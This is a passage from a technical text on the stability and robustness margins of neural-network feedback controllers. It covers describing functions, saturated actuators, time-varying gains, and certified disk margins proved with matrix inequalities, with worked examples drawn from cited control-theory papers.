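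With several states or a dead time, the worse side of a kink is no longer a reliable guide to stability. The three-dimensional system mentioned in an earlier section is unstable on a kink although both sides are stable. Judging by the worse side can also be too strict. At r = 2.5, the four-unit loop fails this test because its steep side is unstable. But in a sine-wave approximation, the error is on the gentle side for more than half of each cycle, and the effective gain is about 6.5, well below the critical 8.50, so oscillations should die out.

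### Larger swings and the describing function

The describing function extends the idea of gain to larger signals. It is the effective gain of a nonlinear element for a sine wave of a given size. Suppose the error is E sin θ, where θ advances steadily with time. The policy's action then repeats with the same period but is no longer a pure sine wave. The method keeps only the part of the action at the original frequency, on the assumption that the process filters out most of the faster parts. For a policy that is symmetric about zero, dividing the amplitude of this part by E gives

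N(E) = (4/(πE)) ∫ u(E sin θ) sin θ dθ, with θ from 0 to π/2.

For a linear policy u = ke, this integral gives N = k at every amplitude.

Tebaldi and Zanasi (2026), in *An Approach for the Qualitative Graphical Representation of the Describing Function*, point out that one can split any piecewise-linear function, including one with jumps, into a few standard parts and add up their describing functions. The four-unit policy is the sum of a straight line of slope 4 and a dead zone, which is zero up to an error of 0.5 and has slope 8 beyond it. The dead zone contributes only while the error exceeds 0.5, that is, while sin θ is greater than a = 0.5/E. Integrating over that part of the cycle gives

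N(E) = 4 for E up to 0.5,

N(E) = 12 − (16/π) [arcsin a + a √(1 − a²)] for larger E.

An oscillation sustains itself if N(E) G(jω) = −1, where G is the rest of the loop, here e^(−0.2s)/(s + 1). This is the earlier stability limit with the effective gain N(E) in place of the policy's slope, so N(E) must equal the critical slope of 8.50, which gives E = 1.43.

Replacing the slope with N(E) in the earlier formulas also gives margins for each size of swing.

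| Swing of the error | Effective gain | Upper gain margin | Delay margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.5 or less | 4.00 | 2.13 | 0.271 min |
| ±0.75 | 5.75 | 1.48 | 0.108 min |
| ±1.00 | 7.13 | 1.19 | 0.043 min |
| ±1.25 | 8.04 | 1.06 | 0.013 min |
| ±1.43 | 8.50 | 1.00 | 0 |

The delay margin falls even faster than the gain margin as swings grow, from 16 seconds for small swings to about 2.5 seconds for swings of ±1.

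The effective gain is below 8.50 for swings smaller than ±1.43, which die out, and above 8.50 for larger swings, which grow. The oscillation at ±1.43 is therefore an unstable limit cycle, and nobody would observe it as a lasting oscillation. If the effective gain fell with amplitude instead, the limit cycle would be stable and the loop would settle into it. Tebaldi and Zanasi give a graphical version of this rule, which plots the point −1/N(E) on the Nyquist diagram of G. The limit cycle is stable if the point leaves the region enclosed by the Nyquist curve as E grows, and unstable if it enters.

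A quick check doesn't require an integral. For a policy without jumps, N(E) starts at the slope around zero and approaches the outermost slope as swings become very large. Here it goes from 4 to 12, so it must equal 8.50 at some swing size. Whenever the critical slope lies between the innermost and outermost slopes, some swing is large enough to change whether the loop is stable.

Tebaldi and Zanasi describe the method as approximate and suitable for fast qualitative analysis, so its results need checking. One check is to calculate how much of the neglected signal returns to the policy. At E = 1.43, the action contains a component at three times the original frequency that is about 12% as large as the main one. The process passes this component only a third as well, so it makes up about 4% of the error signal, and the sine-wave assumption is reasonable. Simulation is a more direct check.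 The loop settles when the setpoint jumps from 0 to 1 but diverges when it jumps from 0 to 2. The initial error equals the size of the jump, so this is consistent with the threshold of 1.43. Ramping the setpoint keeps the error small and avoids the divergence, but a large enough disturbance could still cause it.

At other setpoints, the error oscillates around a nonzero mean e₀ and has the form e₀ + E sin θ. A second equation determines e₀ by requiring the average action to hold the average output. At r = 2 this gives a threshold of about 1.4, almost the same as at r = 0. At r = 3 it predicts a stable limit cycle of ±0.145, close to the simulated ±0.15.

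Smooth networks rarely have a describing function that one can write down. *Shaping oscillations via mixed feedback* (2021) notes this for smooth symmetric functions and uses a piecewise-linear approximation to a saturating curve instead. For a trained policy it is usually easier to compute the average numerically. With n angles θ_i spaced evenly round a full cycle,

N(E) ≈ (2/(nE)) Σ u(E sin θ_i) sin θ_i.

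This formula covers policies with one input and a symmetric response. If a policy reads several sensors, one can inject a sine wave at the actuator, compute the sine wave that the linearized plant produces at each sensor, and feed them all to the network together. The component of the network's output at the injected frequency gives a loop transfer function for that amplitude, and one can read margins from it as before. The engineer should repeat this for several amplitudes, up to the largest swing the plant is likely to see.

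Describing functions cover oscillations, but a disturbance may also move the whole state far from rest. Izzo and colleagues tested their quadcopter networks for this by simulating a flight that starts 4 m to one side of the target and expressing every later state as a seventh-order polynomial in the deviation from that start. After one and a half times the optimal flight time of 2.06 seconds, the terms at every order had fallen below 0.001 in size, so flights with slightly different starts had all reached hover. The team used the last two orders to estimate that this holds for deviations of up to about 0.1, in a norm that combines metres, metres per second and radians. The estimate is not a proof, because the polynomial leaves out higher-order terms.

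A stable loop can also leave its permitted range, and even an accurate margin calculation would not detect this. Xu and Tran trained one pendulum controller on a linearized model and then simulated it on a fuller one. It stabilized the pendulum on both, with only small differences in the motion, but on the fuller model the cart moved slightly further and crossed its safety limit of 0.2 m.

### Saturated actuators

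Actuator limits change these results because they lower the effective gain for large swings. If the four-unit policy's actuator is limited to ±20, the effective gain rises to a peak and falls back to 8.50 at a swing of about ±2.6. Oscillations larger than ±1.43 then grow to ±2.6 and stay there. With a limit below about ±13, the effective gain at r = 0 never reaches 8.50 and even large oscillations die out, though the margin may be small. With a limit of ±10, for example, the effective gain peaks at 7.8, so a 9% gain increase would be enough for a lasting oscillation.

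A loop that settles near an actuator limit has misleadingly large margins, as the earlier valve example showed, and at a hard limit the margins become infinite. Suppose the actuator cannot deliver more than 3 and the setpoint is 4. The output stops at 3, leaving an error of 1. The policy requests 8, and small changes in that request have no effect, so there is no feedback to destabilize the loop. This operating point would look safest in a list of margins, but a change in load passes to the output in full, whereas at r = 2 feedback reduces it to a fifth. The list should therefore also include the sensitivity at zero frequency, S(0), which is 1 when there is no feedback, and the distance of each action from its limits.

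When a system has several actuators, some may reach their limits while others have not. Menner and Lavretsky (2025), in *Robust Linear Design for Flight Control Systems with Operational Constraints*, compute margins for every such combination on a model of an aircraft's roll and yaw. The ailerons can move by 3° and the rudder by 2°. One of the two controllers only clips its commands at these limits. The other also adjusts its integrators near a limit, so that the command approaches the limit gradually and the loop stays closed.

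| Actuators at their limits | Clipped commands | Adjusted integrators |
|---|---|---|
| None | −23.4 to 27.8 dB, 57° | −23.4 to 27.8 dB, 57° |
| Aileron | no margin, unstable | −23.4 to 28.0 dB, 57° |
| Rudder | −5.9 to 5.8 dB, 29° | −20.1 to 27.5 dB, 57° |
| Both | unlimited gain, 60° | −19.9 to 27.6 dB, 57° |

With clipped commands, the margins are excellent when no limit is reached, but they do not reveal the instability in the second row. When only the aileron saturates, its part of the controller stops working while the rudder's part continues, and the remaining loop is unstable. When both saturate, no loop is left and the gain margin is unlimited. In a simulated turn with clipped commands, one of the integrators kept accumulating error, the yaw rate oscillated heavily, and the aircraft exceeded its sideslip limit.

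A neural policy with clipped actions needs the same table. With m actuators, there are 2^m combinations of saturated and unsaturated actuators, so ten actuators give 1,024. To analyse a combination, one sets the saturated actuators' rows of the policy Jacobian to zero and computes the margins with the modified Jacobian. The Jacobian should come from a state where those actuators are saturated, since its other rows may differ there.

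Menner and Lavretsky compute each row assuming that the set of saturated actuators stays fixed. In flight, actuators saturate and recover within seconds, and a loop that is stable in every row may still become unstable when it switches between rows.

### Operating points that move

A loop can be stable at every fixed operating point and still become unstable when it moves between them. The earlier 1 kg mass on a frictionless track shows how. With the policy u = −x − v, where x is position and v is velocity, the loop has a phase margin of 52° and tolerates any positive gain. Suppose the policy also reads a third measurement, such as a machine's speed, and becomes u = −100x − 10v at another value of that measurement. This loop behaves like the first running ten times faster, so its gain and phase margins are the same.

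Suppose the third measurement switches the policy back and forth, with 0.24 seconds of the fast setting followed by 1.21 seconds of the slow one. The mass starts at rest, 1 m from its target. It reaches the target at 3 m/s just as the fast setting ends. The slow setting then brakes gently, so the mass comes to rest 1.63 m beyond the target. The next cycle repeats this in the other direction, so the deviation grows by a factor of 1.63 every 1.45 seconds.

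The problem disappears if the operating point changes slowly enough. Deviations under the slow setting shrink with a time constant of 2 seconds, so the mass would nearly settle before the next switch if that setting lasted ten seconds. Margins at fixed points are therefore a reasonable guide when setpoints, loads and speeds change much more slowly than the loop settles, but a poor one for a drone in aggressive flight or a policy whose slope changes during every oscillation.

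Conversely, a loop can appear stable while its operating point moves, although it would be unstable if the point stopped moving. Ito and Wasa (2025), in *Data-Driven Adaptive PID Control Based on Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, simulate a mass on a spring whose controller changes its three gains every 0.2 seconds. An optimizer chooses the gains using a neural network's predictions of the motion. The setpoint changed at 20 and 40 seconds, and the mass followed it to within about 0.01 m, whereas under a controller with fixed gains the mass kept oscillating.

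Ito and Wasa treated the gains at each moment as constant and computed the shortest distance from the Nyquist curve to −1, making it negative if the loop with those frozen gains was unstable. The signed distance became negative after 20 seconds, when the tracking still looked good. To test this, they repeated the run, froze the gains at 25 seconds and added a constant load. The position diverged, and since a constant load cannot destabilize a linear loop, the loop with the frozen gains must already have been unstable.

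A controller can therefore succeed in a run with changing gains even though it would fail if its optimizer stopped updating. A policy whose slope depends on a measured speed or load could fail in the same way if that measurement became stuck. Freezing the policy's slope at several moments of a simulation and adding a small disturbance would reveal this weakness.

To find instability caused by the motion itself, the engineer has to test the loop while it moves. One way is to simulate the fastest changes of setpoint, load and speed that the plant could undergo. Another is to linearize at every step of a simulated trajectory and multiply the one-step matrices in order. If the product keeps shrinking, small deviations from that trajectory die out. For the switching mass, the product over each cycle has an eigenvalue of −1.63, which shows the instability. The result applies only to the trajectory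 tested, so the engineer should repeat the calculation for several trajectories.

Designers can also require every frozen loop to be stable. For their mass, spring and damper, Ito and Wasa derive the condition

(K_d + 0.5)(K_p + 1) > K_i,

where K_p, K_i and K_d are the proportional, integral and derivative gains. They added a penalty that keeps the optimizer away from the boundary of this condition. The distance to −1 then stayed close to 1.0 for almost the whole run, tracking improved, and the loop remained stable when they froze the gains at 25 seconds and added the load. Ito and Wasa point out that frozen analysis does not guarantee stability while the gains are changing. They could also write the condition down only because the plant was linear. For a nonlinear plant, such as the two-joint robot arm they also simulated, they consider such conditions typically intractable.

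## Margins that can be proved for the nonlinear policy

One can prove a disk margin for the policy itself by keeping every activation function in the calculation rather than replacing the network with its linearization. This certified margin covers large deviations as well as small ones. Junnarkar and colleagues show how to compute it and how to train a network that has it. Their proof uses bounds on the activation functions rather than their exact shapes, which keeps the calculation manageable but can make the proved margin smaller than the real one.

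### Bounds in place of curves

Junnarkar and colleagues first separate the linear part of the policy from its activation functions:

dx_k/dt = A x_k + B₁w + B₂y,

v = C₁x_k + D₁w + D₂y,

u = C₂x_k + D₃w + D₄y,

w = φ(v).

Here y is the measurement, u is the action and x_k is the policy's memory, if it has any. The vector v holds the inputs to all the activation functions, and w holds their outputs. In an ordinary layered network, D₁ passes each layer's outputs to the next layer. The term D₄y is a direct linear path from measurement to action.

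The graphs of tanh and relu both lie between the horizontal axis and the line of slope 1. This property is a sector bound, and for each unit it amounts to the inequality

w_i(v_i − w_i) ≥ 0.

The disk perturbation needs a bound too. In the earlier formula for the disk, the error δ was a complex number smaller than α. The proof replaces it with any system Δ that turns a signal v_p into a signal w_p and satisfies

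∫ w_p² dt ≤ α² ∫ v_p² dt

over every interval that starts at time zero. In other words, the energy of the output is at most α² times that of the input. An inequality of this type, on the time integral of squares and products of signals, is an integral quadratic constraint. It admits all the filters that stay inside the disk, and also errors that are nonlinear or change with time.

A disk margin does not cover a pure delay, because the delay's phase lag takes it outside the disk at high frequencies. A phase margin cannot be converted into a delay margin either, because a nonlinear policy has no fixed crossover frequency at which to do the conversion. Proving a delay margin therefore requires a separate constraint for the delay.

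### One inequality for the whole loop

The proof looks for a Lyapunov function, a measure of the deviation from rest that is positive everywhere except at the resting state. Junnarkar and colleagues use V = xᵀXx, where x contains the states of plant and policy and X is a positive definite matrix. For a policy with one action, they search for an X and nonnegative weights λ_p and λ_i such that

dV/dt + λ_p(α²v_p² − w_p²) + Σ 2λ_i w_i(v_i − w_i) ≤ 0

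for all values of x, w_p and w. The sector bounds make the last term nonnegative, and the energy bound does the same for the integral of the middle term. V can therefore never exceed its starting value, wherever the loop starts and whichever perturbation in the class acts on it. If the inequality is strict, deviations also die out.

The left-hand side is quadratic in the signals, so the condition is equivalent to one matrix having no positive eigenvalue. For a fixed α, this matrix is linear in X and the weights, so a standard semidefinite-programming solver can search for them. Bisecting on α then gives the largest margin the method can prove. Unlike the injection tests, this bisection cannot skip an unstable band, because a proof for one α also covers every smaller α.

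### What the proof assumes

The plant must be linear, or linear apart from components that have bounds of their own. Junnarkar, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Synthesis of Stabilizing Recurrent Equilibrium Network Controllers*, handle an inverted pendulum this way by treating the difference between the angle and its sine as a function with a slope between 0 and 2. They also trained a policy with a proof of stability for a learned neural-network model of the pendulum. The proof did not cover the true pendulum, but in simulation the policy stabilized it from all 49 starting points they tried.

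The method also excludes biases, which could move the resting state away from zero. Newer proofs remove this restriction by comparing two trajectories of the same loop. The biases cancel, and for tanh or relu the difference between two outputs still lies between zero and the difference between the inputs. Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2026), in *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers*, show that for such activations the same matrix inequality proves stability around a nonzero resting state.

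The direct linear path matters because the sector bound allows every slope from 0 to 1. The proof can succeed only if the loop has a disk margin of at least α for every combination of fixed slopes in that range substituted for the activation functions. If all the slopes are zero, only the policy's linear part remains, and it must stabilize the plant alone. The proof therefore cannot succeed for a layered network without a direct linear path if the plant is unstable. Computing the local margin for a few combinations of slopes takes little time and can show in advance that the proof will fail.

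For an unstable plant with a limited actuator, no proof can cover every starting point. One of Calafiore and El Ghaoui's examples is the plant x_(t+1) = 1.5x_t + u_t, with u between −1 and 1. If x exceeds 2, even the strongest correction, u = −1, leaves it larger than before. A proof for such a loop has to include the region of starting points for which it holds.

### A flexible rod on a cart

Junnarkar and colleagues tested their training method on a simulated cart carrying a one-metre flexible steel rod. The policy measures only the position of the rod's tip and sets the force on the cart. It has two internal states and 16 tanh units, and its reward is higher for small deviations and small forces.

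Training alternates between two steps. The first is an ordinary reinforcement-learning step that changes the weights to increase the reward. The second checks whether the required margin can still be proved and, if not, replaces the weights with nearby ones for which it can. Finding such weights directly is difficult, because the inequality contains products of the weights and the unknown matrix X. A change of variables from *Synthesizing Neural Network Controllers with Closed-Loop Dissipativity Guarantees* (2024) makes the search convex once the perturbation's weight λ_p is fixed.

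The required balanced disk margin was 0.353, well below the usual 0.83. It guarantees tolerance of about 3 dB of gain change in either direction and 20° of phase change. The highest possible reward was 4,000.

| Controller | Proved disk margin | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Two networks trained for reward alone | none | about 3,000 each |
| Network with the margin requirement | 0.353 | about 2,250 |
| Linear controller with the same requirement | 0.353 | about 1,500 |

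The margin requirement reduced the network's reward by about a quarter, but the reward was still about 50% higher than that of a linear controller with the same guarantee. The rewards are averages over only three training runs per controller, on one plant. Part of the reduction may come from the proof method, which can reject weights that are robust enough.

Junnarkar and colleagues trained on the flexible model but proved the margin on a simpler one with a rigid rod, so the guarantee does not directly apply to the simulated rod. For the masses they give, the ratio of the flexible model's response to the rigid one's is 1 at low frequencies and tends to about −0.13 at high frequencies. The proved disk contains real factors only from 0.70 to 1.43, so it does not cover this difference. The loop may still be stable, since its gain is normally low at high frequencies, but the proof does not establish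 that it is. The simulation also limited the force to 20 N, while the rigid model has no limit. The flexible model is linear too, so a natural next step would be to run the final check on it.

### Between the proved margin and the local one

Let α_true be the largest α for which the nonlinear loop stays stable from every starting point under every perturbation in the class. A proof that the loop has this stability for some α shows that α_true is at least that large.

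The local disk margin limits α_true from above. Take the worst perturbation constructed in the section on disk margins and make it slightly larger. It then gives the linearized loop an unstable pole, so even tiny deviations grow in the nonlinear loop. Therefore

α_proved ≤ α_true ≤ α_local.

All three values must refer to the same plant model, loop break and skew, and the policy must be differentiable at its resting state. If the two outer values are close, the engineer knows the real margin well. If they are far apart, either the proof is too conservative or the policy is less robust to large deviations than to small ones.

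The four-unit policy illustrates both cases. Its first two units compute 4 relu(e) − 4 relu(−e), which is exactly 4e. A policy with only these two units is linear and has a disk margin of 0.64 on the process with dead time. But if the proof bounds each unit separately, each can have any slope from 0 to 4, so the total slope can be anywhere from 0 to 8 and can vary with time. For a single bounded function, the proof has a frequency-domain version called the circle criterion, which also handles dead time. With a lower slope of 0, it proves stability only up to an upper slope of 7.0. Because the upper bound of 8 exceeds this limit, the proof fails even without a perturbation, although the loop is robust. Rewriting the two units as a direct linear path, 4e, recovers the full margin of 0.64.

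The complete four-unit policy is then 4e plus a term whose slope lies between 0 and 8. No proof for all starting points can succeed, because the loop diverges when the setpoint jumps from 0 to 2.

A proof limited to smaller errors can still succeed. While the error stays within ±E, with E at least 0.5, the ratio of action to error lies between 4 and 12 − 4/E. With a lower limit of 4, the circle criterion proves stability for ratios up to 8.08, and so for errors up to ±1.02. Multiplying both limits by a gain factor gives a proved upper gain margin for each error range, which can be compared with the earlier sine-wave estimate.

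| Error stays within | Proved upper gain margin | Sine-wave estimate |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.50 | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| ±0.75 | 1.23 | 1.48 |
| ±1.00 | 1.01 | 1.19 |

The proved values are lower partly because they cover motions of any shape, while the estimate covers only sine waves.

Using such a result also requires showing that the error stays within the range. *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) does this for a linear plant by finding a region of starting states from which the loop returns to rest. It also centres the bounds on the resting input of each activation function, which can be nonzero. Limiting the range can tighten the bounds considerably. For a tanh unit whose input stays within ±0.5, the lower slope rises from 0 to 0.92. As the range shrinks, the bounds approach the unit's slope at its resting input, so for a smooth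 policy with a single action, the proved margin approaches the local one.

When the gap between the two margins is wide, a practical first step is to simulate the loop under large disturbances, with perturbations sized between those margins. A run that diverges reveals a real weakness and lowers the upper limit on α_true. If no run diverges, a less conservative proof may be worth the computing time.

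### Tighter proofs and larger networks

In a recent experiment, most of the gap came from the proof method. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak, 2026) studied an inverted pendulum with limited torque, whose actuator gain could be wrong by up to 25%. The policy had two internal states and eight ReLU units. The paper compared the matrix inequality with a program that bounds the actual equations of the network and pendulum, splitting the set of states into smaller pieces where necessary.

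| Method | Area of the proved region (rad²/s) | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix inequality | 0.80 | 2 seconds |
| Direct bounds, same policy and Lyapunov function | 6.0 | 21 minutes |
| Direct bounds after training both further | 8.1 | 115 minutes |

The first two rows concern the same loop, so the more than sevenfold difference is due entirely to the method. The proof covers gain factors from 0.75 to 1.25, including ones that vary with time. It does not cover phase lag, because it limits the error at each instant, and a delayed signal can differ from the original by any proportion at a given instant. The proof therefore establishes a gain margin within a region, but not a disk margin.

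Matrix inequalities can also become too large to solve. In *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026) solved the full inequality for networks of 60 layers with 50 units each on a laptop with 16 GB of memory, but the laptop ran out of memory at 80 layers. The size of the main inequality in their reduced version depends only on the widths of the last two layers, and this version worked for networks with 5,000 layers.

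They also applied it to a simulated spacecraft docking, in which a network with two layers of 256 units adds corrections to a linear controller. They allowed the gain of each of the two thrusters to be wrong by 5%, independently of the other, and computed an upper limit on how strongly thrust disturbances affect the spacecraft's position and velocity. The full inequality gave a limit of 1.15 and the best reduced version gave 1.23, so the reduction lost little precision here. The simplest method, which summarizes the whole network by its largest slope, gave 1.79. To obtain a gain margin instead, one could increase the 5% error until the proof fails.

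### Policies that are stable by construction

Some policies have a structure that makes the loop stable for any choice of weights, so training needs no separate stability check. One example is the Youla-REN, from *React to Surprises* (Barbara, Wang and colleagues, 2025). It starts from a conventional controller that already stabilizes the plant and a model that predicts the next measurement. A neural network, itself stable for any weights, receives the difference between the actual and predicted measurements and adds a correction to the action.

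If the plant is linear and the model is exact, the network's corrections do not affect the difference it receives, since the model predicts their effect perfectly. No feedback path runs through the network, so it cannot destabilize the loop. This guarantee provides no margin, because a gain error in the actuator makes the prediction wrong and creates a feedback path through the network.

Such policies can be very fragile. For linear plants, the structure can represent every controller that achieves the kind of stability it guarantees, including controllers with almost no margin. One example is the earlier minimum-variance policy for the process with dead time. With the highest frequencies filtered out, this policy fits the structure, and its delay margin can still be arbitrarily short.

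Barbara and colleagues also trained Youla-RENs on Doyle's LQG example. The policies came close to the optimal cost and remained stable in runs much longer than those used in training. For comparison, they trained networks that received the raw measurements and added corrections to the same conventional controller. Some of these appeared stable during the training runs but became unstable in longer ones. The Youla structure therefore prevented a real instability, but policies that come close to this example's fragile optimum probably have thin margins too.

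Limiting how strongly the network reacts can add a margin. Suppose the plant P is stable and needs no conventional controller, and let γ be the largest factor by which the network can amplify a difference between two input signals. If the actuator's true factor is 1 + δ, the prediction error contains the term Pδu. A signal that passes once round the resulting path grows by at most γ|δ| times the peak gain of P. The loop is stable if this product is below 1, which proves a disk margin of at least

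α = 1/(γ × peak gain of P)

at a skew of −1. The example process has a peak gain of 1. With γ = 2, any such policy would therefore tolerate gain factors from 0.5 to 1.5, or phase changes up to 29°. With γ below 0.5 it would tolerate any extra delay, because a signal and its delayed copy differ by at most twice the signal's size. But a network limited this strongly can correct little.

Barbara and colleagues used this kind of limit on a linearized cart-pole whose pole mass can be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.35 kg. The policies remained stable over the whole range, and their performance was close to that of a linear controller designed for the true mass. To avoid an overly strict limit, they allowed the network to react more strongly at some frequencies than at others. The guarantee covers errors in the pole's mass. Covering errors in actuator gain or delay would require repeating the calculation.

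Saccani, Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate (2026), in *Stability-Preserving Online Adaptation of Neural Closed-loop Maps*, let the network's weights change while the controller runs. Because switching between two stable policies can destabilize a loop, they allow an update only when the plant's state is small enough for the new network's gain. This ensures that finite-energy disturbances produce finite-energy responses, but it does not provide a gain, phase or disk margin. According to *Neural Vector Lyapunov-Razumikhin Certificates for Delayed Interconnected Systems* (2026), another family of stable designs, based on energy exchange between components, does not explicitly consider communication delays.

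A developer who uses one of these structures can still compute a margin afterwards. When the plant is linear, the conventional controller, prediction model and network of a Youla-REN together form a linear system connected to activation functions with slopes between 0 and 1. The matrix inequality therefore applies to the complete policy, in its two-trajectory version if the network has biases.
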